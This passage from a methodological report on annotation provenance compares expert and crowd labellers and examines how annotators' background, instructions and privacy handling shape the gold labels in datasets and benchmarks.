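2. The people the team hired have that knowledge.
3. The task gives them enough time and context to use it.

If any of these is false, expert labels may be no better than a crowd's, although they will usually cost more.

### Does knowledge settle the answer?

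For some tasks, almost any fluent reader knows enough to label the data. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to redo five sets of labels that experts had produced. For one set, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was, producing 7,000 ratings for a total of $2.

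Snow and colleagues used the experts' ratings as the standard. Across the six emotions, one expert's ratings correlated at 0.58 on average with the mean of the other five experts' ratings. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.42, but the mean of four workers' ratings reached 0.59, which is the source of the often-repeated finding that four non-experts match one expert. The number of workers needed varied widely by emotion, from two for anger, disgust or sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert.

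The workers also did well on most of the other tasks. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority answer from ten workers matched the gold label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of two portions of the same dataset. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and their majority answer differed from the gold label only once. In that passage, nine out of ten workers chose "head of a country" for "the Egyptian president", while the gold label was "head of a company".

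Combining labels works when different people make different mistakes. If five annotators each independently recognise a threat 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. But if the threat depends on a gesture that each annotator has only a 20% chance of recognising, the majority will be right about 6% of the time, which is worse than asking one annotator. Inel, Draws and Aroyo similarly warn in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that a majority vote can discard correct answers that only a few people gave. A team that mainly wants to avoid misses could count a comment as a threat if even one annotator does, but it would get more false alarms.

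Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected non-experts could learn, and for one of them, on the order of events, they cut the possible answers from fourteen to two, as is common in crowdsourcing. According to *A Methodology for Corpus Annotation through Crowdsourcing*, crowd tasks typically offer two to four categories, while expert projects are advised to stay below ten. A crowd that matches the experts may therefore have answered an easier question. The number of workers needed also varies within a task. One project that labelled names in emails needed four workers per item for names of people but seven for organisations.

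Borin distinguishes linguistic analysis, such as identifying parts of speech, from judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive. Analysis, like medical diagnosis, takes long training and practice, whereas ordinary speakers can supply judgements. If a team wants to know how ordinary readers react to a headline, those readers' ratings are better evidence than a specialist's. Borin doesn't treat the division as strict, and suspects that researchers are too quick to dismiss disagreements about offensive language as subjective when closer analysis might resolve some of them.

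A comparison of labels for abusive comments gives some support to both views. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, had five crowd workers read each of 498 discussion threads from banned Reddit forums and mark comments that inappropriately targeted a person or group. A language model labelled the same threads. The three authors served as the experts and labelled only 39 of the threads. The table shows agreement on whether a comment targeted someone.

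| Labels compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| One crowd worker and another | 0.36 |
| Crowd majority and the experts' adjudicated labels | 0.58 |
| Model and the experts' adjudicated labels | 0.40 |

Individual workers were less consistent than the experts, but a majority of five agreed with the experts' final labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The experts had a much larger advantage in deciding whether the target was taking part in the conversation, where their kappa was 0.65 and the crowd's was 0.14. That distinction comes from the labelling scheme, which the authors had refined over several rounds of discussion. The experts' advantage may therefore come more from familiarity with the scheme than from a better understanding of abuse.

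More training would not have resolved every disagreement among the experts. One thread's title combined a homophobic slur with the words "pride month". It could have been an insult or a gay person's reclaimed use of the slur, and the annotators didn't know who had written it.

Barbarestani and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which labelled 75% of the comments as targeting someone, compared with 55% for the experts' majority vote. One comment it flagged was about versions of the Boeing 747. The model is long out of date, so we can't infer from its mistakes how current models would label the threads.

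### Translation and the claim of human parity

Knowledge makes a clearer difference in judging translations, especially good ones. Läubli and colleagues cite early studies in which crowd workers ranked translation systems much as developers did. But those systems were far weaker than the neural ones that followed, and the developers usually weren't professional translators. Subtler mistakes may take more knowledge to spot, so studies of poor output don't show that crowd workers can judge good output.

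In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual crowd workers had rated individual sentences, and their scores for the system did not differ significantly from those for a professional translation.

Läubli and colleagues tested the claim on the same data. Two professional translators and three researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences by a human, Hassan and colleagues' best system and Google Translate. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above the best system. The researchers put them in the same order, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The professionals agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.25), though more than the researchers did (0.13). With so few raters, individual habits could account for some of the difference between the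 groups.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a much larger comparison, using output from WMT 2020, an annual competition between translation systems. They took 2,000 passages translated from Chinese to English and 1,418 from English to German, and included human translations alongside the machine ones. Crowd workers and one group of professional translators rated the passages from 0 to 6, while a separate group of professionals marked errors, up to five per passage. All the raters were native speakers of the target language.

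The professionals marked errors, and Freitag and colleagues calculated an overall score from them, counting 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. A lower score is better. The two human translations from Chinese scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation scored 5.03.

The table gives the ranks of the two human translations and two of the machine systems from Chinese to English.

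| Translation | Original WMT crowd ranking (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals marking errors (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The original crowd ranking put a professional's work last, below eight machines. But the WMT crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation, not with the Chinese source, and used a different scale. The two middle columns give a fairer test of expertise because both groups used the same scale and could see the whole document. Human B rose from seventh in the crowd's ranking to second in the professionals', while the crowd's favourite fell from first to seventh. Each passage had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd, so part of the difference may be noise.

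The crowd workers' scores also differed less between translations. For English to German, their averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd workers apparently accepted translations in which professionals found serious faults. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' error scores more closely than the crowd workers did.

The original English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, not crowd workers. They ranked one of the human translations last out of ten, while the professionals ranked it third. Their ranking isn't evidence against crowd workers, but it is a good reason to ask who is in a mixed group of "experts".

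Both studies concern systems that are several years old. They undermine the claim that those systems had matched professional translators, but they don't show whether current models have.

### Do the annotators have that knowledge?

A paper that cites a dataset can call its annotators experts even when the original paper did not. Snow and colleagues compared their crowd workers with experts, but Borin found that the papers introducing the datasets had described these annotators as undergraduates, linguistics students or, for the emotion ratings, "annotators". The finding that four non-experts match one expert therefore rests on a comparison with experts whose qualifications remain unstated. Borin found the same problem with another dataset, whose makers called its annotators "researchers" while a later paper called them "experts" and "professional".

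High agreement can't make up for missing qualifications. In the studies Borin reviews, expert teams tend to agree more than non-expert teams, but usually only slightly, and mixed teams agree less than either. Some methodologists prefer to avoid experts because experts may rely on knowledge that isn't in the guidelines. Another team would then struggle to reproduce their labels, even if the labels were correct.

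Instead of relying on job titles, a team can test what annotators know. Snow and colleagues gave each worker's vote a weight based on how well that worker did on items with known answers. In a simple version of their method, for a task with two possible labels:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five workers like the second. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version that also accounted for each worker's bias towards particular labels. It improved accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 on the order of events.

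Testing annotators against known answers reduces the need for experts but does not remove it, because someone has to supply those answers. A test also penalises correct labels where its answer key is wrong. If the social-work students had written the key for the Chicago tweets, a resident who recognised a hostile gesture that the students had missed would have lost marks.

Crowd workers may also give poor labels because they aren't trying. *A Methodology for Corpus Annotation through Crowdsourcing* describes a task that attracted so many careless answers that accuracy fell to 55%. After the designers added questions whose answers they could check, accuracy rose to as much as 75%. A comparison between conscientious experts and unscreened crowd workers will therefore measure effort as well as knowledge.

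### Do they have the time and context to use it?

Läubli and colleagues also tested whether professional translators need to see a whole document to judge a translation. The translators chose between the human translation and the output of Hassan and colleagues' system, sometimes for isolated sentences and sometimes for full news articles. No translator saw the same text both ways. The table shows which version they thought conveyed the meaning better.

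| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Full articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The translators' preference was statistically significant for full articles but not for single sentences. In one article, the system called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the change.

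Context mattered less for fluency. Professional English revisers preferred the human version even when they saw single sentences. A team therefore needs to decide what annotators should judge before choosing how much text to show them.

The 2018 parity finding thus depended on using crowd workers and on judging sentences in isolation. The choice of texts may also have helped the system, because half of the Chinese articles had been translated from English, and translated text is usually simpler.

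### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam came from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered prizes of up to $5,000 and co-authorship of the paper. Before review, contributors had to check that leading AI models failed their questions. About 13,000 questions passed this check, and reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed them. The reviewers concentrated on whether the questions followed the guidelines, and the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

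In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

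Selecting questions that models fail can raise the share of wrong official answers. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. The models give the official answer to 90% of the other 950, so 95 of those pass the filter. They rarely give a wrong official answer, so 49 of the 50 faulty questions pass too. This raises the error rate from 5% to 34% (49 of 144). FutureHouse blamed the benchmark's incentives, which rewarded questions that models failed. Reviewers later had to catch these errors while spending only a few minutes on each question.

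Before releasing the benchmark, its makers had run two audits in which students from leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public benchmark. After FutureHouse's criticism, they also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. That rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if they counted a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer objected. They argued that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed.

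This objection to counting every dissent as an error is reasonable, since a lone reviewer can easily be wrong about an obscure question. But the makers' lower estimates may be too low. In the general audits, the students and organisers discussed each objection until they reached a consensus with the question's author, who could stand to lose a prize or a place on the paper. None of these percentages is strictly a label error rate, because nobody has an independent list of the right answers.

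The makers also said that some answers came from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders would find hard to check. That may explain why a literature search failed to confirm them, but it doesn't fit the paper's description of the answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". A contributor may well have learned something unpublished in the laboratory, but a reader has to take the answer on trust without the experimental record or a second person who has seen the same result.

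The disputed answers made little difference to early scores, because the models the makers first tested got less than 10% of the questions right. They matter far more for a strong model. If 18% of the official answers in a subject are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only 82%, and a model that reproduces some of the mistakes could score higher. After releasing the benchmark, the makers invited the public to report errors. They also announced a regularly updated version.

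### What "labelled by experts" has to specify

For the phrase to carry weight, a provenance record should include:

- **The relevant knowledge and the evidence for it.** This could be a profession, years of a particular kind of work, or a score on test items. "PhD" isn't enough if the question is about a different field.
- **Practice with the scheme.** A specialist who has just met the guidelines may apply them less consistently than an experienced non-specialist.
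- **The experts' share of the work.** The record should give the number of items they labelled and the number of experts per item. In Barbarestani and colleagues' dataset, for example, experts labelled 39 threads out of 498.
- **What the experts did.** Solving a question independently is a stronger check than approving someone else's solution. The record should state how long they spent on each item, how much text they saw and what they could look up.
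- **Their interest in the result.** Readers should know if the experts wrote the questions, built one of the systems or were authors of the paper.

An entry for an invented translation benchmark might read: "Three professional Chinese-to-English translators, each with at least five years' experience in news, independently marked errors in all 150 articles. They had practised on ten other articles. They saw the Chinese original and the complete translation, and spent 40 minutes per article on average. None had worked on the systems." If the entry left out what the translators saw, a reader couldn't tell whether they had judged whole articles or isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues' professionals showed no significant preference for the human translator when they judged isolated sentences.

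## Who labelled and where: background, language and location of annotators

Two people can know the subject and the guidelines equally well and still label a comment differently. If both would keep their labels after rereading the comment, the disagreement is label variation, not error. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems for subjective tasks, warns that lapses of attention also cause disagreement. A team that keeps every dissenting label as a valid perspective will therefore also keep some mistakes.

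Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish errors from differences in background. Suppose two people label "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" as no threat. One explains that the phrase is common where they live and rarely means violence. The other made an error by overlooking a reply that gave the man's home address. The two labels look identical in the data. Whether a personal reaction counts as a valid label also depends on the instructions.

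### What "where" covers

An annotator's country, dialect, recruiting platform and workplace can all affect the labels.

The best evidence on how labels vary with annotators' country comes from Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They asked people in Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate or non-hate. Five people per country labelled each post, and the majority vote became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and the UK agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

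Panels of five will sometimes disagree by chance. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels from the 25 for each post and measured how often the groups' majority labels agreed. The majority labels from pairs of countries agreed less than those from the random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average, so nationality, or something correlated with it, affects the labels.

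Some of these differences may come from missing knowledge. One post was a racist joke set in Harlem, a historically Black part of New York. Most South African annotators labelled it non-hate, while most annotators in the other four countries labelled it hate. Annotators who didn't know this about Harlem could have missed the racism, in which case their label was an error rather than a difference in values.

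Dialect matters within a country. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though other people use them too. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) note in *Annotators with Attitudes* that readers often mistake AAE for obscene or toxic language because of words and endings particular to the dialect. We therefore can't tell from the description "native speaker of English" whether an annotator can judge an AAE post.

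Self-reported fluency is also weak evidence. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive English comments were. All had reported a high level of English, and they could answer "I do not understand this message". North Americans chose this answer about 6% of the time and people in sub-Saharan Africa about 2%, although every region rated the same comments. The North Americans seem unlikely to have understood less, so people elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, or may have guessed.

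The effect of the recruiting platform on labels can be hard to separate from the effect of the country. Lee and colleagues used Prolific in Australia, the UK and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others. The difference may reflect Singaporean culture, or the kind of person who signs up to Tictag.

Crowd workers usually label alone, but some teams bring annotators together. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) gathered national stereotypes from 83 people in 15 countries for *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*. Some took part online and others at a two-hour workshop in a single room. Participants rated how well known each stereotype was in their region and could add new ones, which the software then showed to others in the same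 session. This is a good way to find stereotypes researchers would not think of, but the ratings are less independent than those of strangers working at home.

### Why the mix of annotators matters

The argument for recording annotators' backgrounds depends on three claims: labels vary systematically with background, much of this variation reflects real differences in judgement rather than errors a team could correct, and categories such as age, gender and race capture it. If all three hold, readers need to know who the annotators were to know whose judgement a gold label represents.

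Suppose 60% of people in group A would call a post offensive, compared with 30% in group B. A team asks 100 people and takes the majority label:

| Pool | Expected "offensive" labels | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 80 from A, 20 from B | 48 + 6 = 54 | Offensive |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | 30 + 15 = 45 | Not offensive |

The gold label has flipped, although no annotator has changed their mind or made a mistake. If *a* is the share of the pool from group A, the expected share of "offensive" labels is 0.6*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), which exceeds one half when group A makes up more than two-thirds of the pool.

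Many datasets have only three annotators per item, so the gold label also depends partly on chance. Three people from group A would produce the label "offensive" about 65% of the time, three from group B about 22% of the time, and two from A with one from B about 50% of the time.

Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish the people who supply a benchmark's content and judgements from the people whose needs its scores are meant to reflect. In this example, a developer whose users come equally from both groups would get the wrong majority label from the first pool.

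### How large are the differences?

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) studied how annotators' backgrounds affect their annotations in four tasks. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. The annotators rated how offensive Reddit comments were, answered questions about short passages, rewrote work emails to make them more polite, and rated the politeness of emails.

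The table shows differences between groups after allowing for the item they judged. Ratings run from 1 to 5. For question answering, the score is F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic, compared with Asian | −0.41 | +0.06* | −0.15 |
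| White, compared with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with the youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00* |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05* | −0.14 | +0.06 |

\* Not statistically significant in Pei and Jurgens's analysis.

Most of these differences are small, but a fifth of a point can matter if a team counts every comment with an average above 3 as offensive. Pei and Jurgens's main results include no comparison between groups for the rewriting task.

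The significance tests for offensiveness allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. This is a serious weakness because each annotator rated about 50 comments, so one person who finds almost everything offensive would count as about 50 separate pieces of evidence about their group.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis with an allowance for each annotator's general severity. The estimates barely changed but became much less certain. For Black annotators compared with Asian annotators, the difference went from 0.18 to 0.19, while its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. None of the group differences remained significant.

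This doesn't show that the groups judge alike. The data are compatible with a difference from about −0.13 to +0.50, because splitting 262 annotators by race, age, gender and education leaves few people in some groups. Pei and Jurgens analysed politeness and question answering in a similar way, so those tests need the same caution, although more annotators took part in them.

Average differences can also hide effects that appear only for certain texts. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language and tested combinations of annotators' characteristics and features of the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In a hate-speech dataset, the effect of age depended on ideology. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

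These patterns don't always hold for new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the D3CODE annotators into halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half the effects appeared in both. Matching a new panel to an old one by age, gender and country therefore doesn't guarantee that it will label the same way.

### Beliefs and African American English

Sap and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swearing but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set designed to measure racist attitudes.

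The table gives correlations between these answers and the participants' average ratings.

| Participant's beliefs | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | +0.25 |

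People who scored higher for racist beliefs were much less likely to see racism in the anti-Black posts, and very slightly more likely to see it in the AAE posts. Participants' race mattered less than these beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as somewhat more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of the AAE posts did not differ significantly.

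Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic. They ran a larger test with 571 posts, each rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but the annotators' race again made no significant difference. An annotator's race is a poor proxy for knowing the dialect, since attitudes to AAE vary among Black Americans and many other people now use it online. A team that needs annotators who understand AAE should ask them directly whether they do.

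Papers seldom report the annotator beliefs that mattered most here. Kunilovskaya and colleagues labelled 41 papers by hand and found none that reported annotators' political orientation.

### A genuine disagreement may still be unsuitable for a benchmark

Pei and Jurgens argue that differences between groups on subjective tasks are valid differences of view. But a correlation between labels and background can't establish this, because errors can also vary with background. Their question-answering task had official answers, and accuracy still varied with race, age and education. They link the racial differences to unequal schooling in the United States. In 8 of 50 imperfect responses that were checked, the crowd workers were right and the official answer was wrong.

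The way a team divides items among annotators can also create false patterns. In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to posts with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters. On inspection, this looked like an accident of which posts those annotators had received. None of the four datasets identified the batches in which annotators received items, which makes such accidents harder to detect. A provenance record can include a batch number without revealing anything personal.

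Even a sincere judgement may be the wrong evidence for a benchmark. Someone with strongly racist beliefs may label an anti-Black post harmless and stand by that label however often they reread the post. A survey of how the public reacts to such posts should include that label, because it reflects the annotator's actual view. A team building a benchmark to measure whether posts demean Black people has good reason to give the label less weight, or to select annotators differently. The team has to state whether it wanted to measure public reactions or whether posts are demeaning, because the labels alone don't show which.

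Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, on the anti-Black posts from their larger study. Its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive, but the detector would have looked better on a benchmark labelled by the first group.

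### What demographic categories fail to predict

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that standard demographic categories capture the variation between annotators. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict how a particular person will label a comment. The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual will do from the average of their group.

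One study used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The basic model learned from each person's own labels. A second version also learned from everyone who shared that person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third version shuffled people between groups at random, so any benefit could not come from real demographic information.

The real groups gave no significant advantage. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. But the model was trained on three quarters of the data, including about 17 labels from each person, and tested on the rest. The result therefore shows only that demographic categories add little once we know how a person labels. The groups' averages could still differ, and the categories could still be useful when we know nothing else about someone.

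Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain how group differences can be real and still predict individuals poorly. They divide a label into three parts:

label = typical judgement of the text + shift linked to background + individual remainder

The remainder includes personal taste, mood and slips. If its variance is σ² for one person, it is σ²/*n* for the average of *n* independent people. Averaging reduces this individual noise but does not change the group's shift.

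The earlier example shows the same thing. If half the annotators come from each group, guessing "not offensive" every time is right 55% of the time. Knowing each annotator's group raises that to only 65%. The 30-percentage-point difference between the groups would be obvious with 100 people from each, but membership accounts for just 9% of the variance in the individual labels.

Wang and colleagues measured this share in three real datasets, including POPQUORN and D3CODE. No single demographic category accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

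They also asked language models to predict the labels with and without each annotator's demographic profile. Adding the profile made almost no difference to accuracy on individual labels, which stayed at about 0.59. It helped more with predicting the share of all annotators who would call a text offensive, reducing the average squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain may come just from varying the model's input. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same answer for every annotator, so its average will tend towards 0% or 100%.

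More specific questions may capture more of the variation. Maurer and colleagues analysed three samples from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had used, and found that only two individual characteristics had a clear effect in every sample: whether annotators were happy to see a given comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers nearly restate the toxicity label, so they don't explain much about why someone gave it.

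Small panels can't show which characteristics of the annotators explain their disagreements. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three annotators per country, each a national of the country whose comments they labelled. The paper states that panels of this size are too small to attribute disagreement to particular characteristics. If the one man on a team disagrees with the two women, the reason could be his gender or anything else about him. Recording nationality is still useful, because it shows that people familiar with each country did the labelling.

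### Tasks where background matters little

Demographic background matters least when the text determines the answer and every annotator has the language skills and knowledge to find it. Examples include marking the verb in a simple sentence, finding people's names in an article, and choosing the meaning of "president" in a clear passage. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant differences between men and women on four language tasks. Men and women also gave almost the same offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, although non-binary annotators' ratings were about 0.2 points lower than men's. The gap between men and women might be larger in a dataset of comments about women.

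Country and language can still matter for factual tasks. Most British annotators would read 03/04/2025 as 3 April, and most Americans as 4 March. For reading comprehension, a short test would measure annotators' ability more directly than questions about their race or education.

### What to collect and what to release

Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for more demographic information should not lead authors to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. Davani and colleagues let annotators describe themselves as non-binary, but set no recruitment quota for this group because collecting this information is unsafe in many countries. European data-protection law also has stricter rules for information such as ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation.

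A team should therefore start with the comparison it needs to make. For a benchmark of AAE posts, familiarity with the dialect is relevant, while religion probably isn't. Annotators should be free to decline to answer. Pei and Jurgens explained why they were asking and offered a "prefer not to disclose" option, and more than 95% of the annotators in their offensiveness task completed the questionnaire. In GENDIS, eight of the nine annotators supplied their own details, and the research team filled in the ninth person's from what it knew. Leaving that entry blank would have protected the person's choice better.

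Removing names is not enough to make annotators anonymous. Each GENDIS team had one man and two women, so country and gender single out three of the nine annotators. If a dataset like this listed both beside every label, a colleague who knew the team could look up how the Kenyan man labelled each comment. In larger datasets, combinations of details can also single people out. Only 23 of the 5,002 people in Orlikowski and colleagues' sample were non-binary, and adding age, education and sexual orientation would probably make many of them unique.

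Teams can release the information at several levels of detail:

| Release | What others can do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merged labels and totals for the whole pool | See who took part overall | Nobody can check whether groups disagreed |
| Individual labels under random codes, without personal details | Study disagreement, or remove one person's labels | No comparison between groups |
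| Totals for each item and group, such as "12 of 20 UK annotators" | Recalculate the majority for a different mix of people | A very small group can reveal individuals |
| Individual labels with personal details | Study combinations of characteristics and allow for each person's severity | The greatest risk of identification |

A sensible default is to provide individual labels under random codes, together with totals for the pool. The codes should not be a recruiting platform's worker numbers, since those may link a person's answers across datasets. Ivetta and colleagues gave each workshop participant a random identifier with no link to personal information. This protects privacy, but if a participant later wants to withdraw their labels, the team can't find them unless the participant has kept the code.

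If group comparisons matter, a team can add broad categories and combine or omit any with only a few people. It can also restrict access to the detailed file. Sap and colleagues, whose data included scores for racist beliefs, offered an anonymised version to researchers who contacted them.

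## How the labels were made: instructions, merging of judgements and machine help

Two teams could have the same people label the same comments and still produce gold labels that mean different things. One team might ask whether a comment breaks a written rule, while the other asks whether the reader finds it threatening. The teams might also merge the answers differently, or use a model for some of the labelling.

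### Applying a rule or giving a view

Annotators given prescriptive instructions apply a rule whether or not they agree with it, while those given descriptive instructions record their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) proposed these terms in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and argued that dataset makers should choose one approach according to the intended use. For example, a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive ones.

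The same annotator can correctly give the same text different labels under the two approaches. Someone who finds "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" menacing should label it a threat if the team asks for a personal view, but "no threat" if the guidelines count only explicit mentions of violence.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful, but each group had different instructions. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

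| Group | Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The raw agreement figures overstate how consistent the descriptive and control groups were. Chance alone would have given about 67% agreement in both, a figure worked out from their kappas.

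The control group is the most useful one for interpreting other datasets. Its members had a definition and a question that discouraged personal opinion, yet they agreed no more than people who gave their own views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. A paper's statement that its annotators "received a definition of hate speech" is therefore little reason to think they all applied it. The detailed guidelines did increase agreement, at least for these 200 posts.

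When annotators disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the case, and the team should find out which. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be what the team wanted to record, so a low kappa is not evidence of poor work.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Whoever writes prescriptive guidelines decides whose view becomes the rule, although readers can see the rule and dispute it. Descriptive labels can represent a population only if the team recruits dozens or even hundreds of people from it for each item, which few datasets do. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two approaches, because their labels neither follow one rule nor represent the opinions of a known group.

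In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue that the task is often at fault for bad labels, which teams tend to blame on the annotators. They imagine researchers who ask for labels that "represent a good output from a chatbot" and give no other instructions. Even a careful annotator could only guess which chatbot and what "good" means, so hiring better people wouldn't help.

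They also question SHP, a Stanford dataset that turns upvotes on Reddit into choices between two replies. Reddit users could upvote as many replies as they liked, and nobody had asked them to choose between two. A record that calls these labels only "human preferences" would leave out how they were made.

### Patterns left by examples and prolific writers

For many benchmarks, crowd workers write the test items as well as the answers, for example by reading a passage and writing questions about it. Their instructions usually include a few sample questions, which workers tend to copy.

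*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) identified the most common phrase pattern among the samples in the instructions for each of 14 benchmarks. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of a benchmark's samples and about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. In MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, every sample question on the length of events began with "How long", and so did 88% of the test questions on that subject, although workers could have asked "What is the duration of" or "For how much time". When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing workers any samples, the usual patterns became much rarer.

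A system can then score well by learning the favoured kind of question. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, a language model, on six of the benchmarks. The smaller model's average F1 score was 53.2 on test items with the pattern and 48.0 on the rest. The larger model's scores were 54.8 and 53.4, and on three of the six benchmarks it did better on items without the pattern. Some of these gaps may simply reflect easier questions.

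Individual writers also leave recognisable patterns in a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to identify who wrote each question, and it recognised this person's questions with an F1 score of 0.80.

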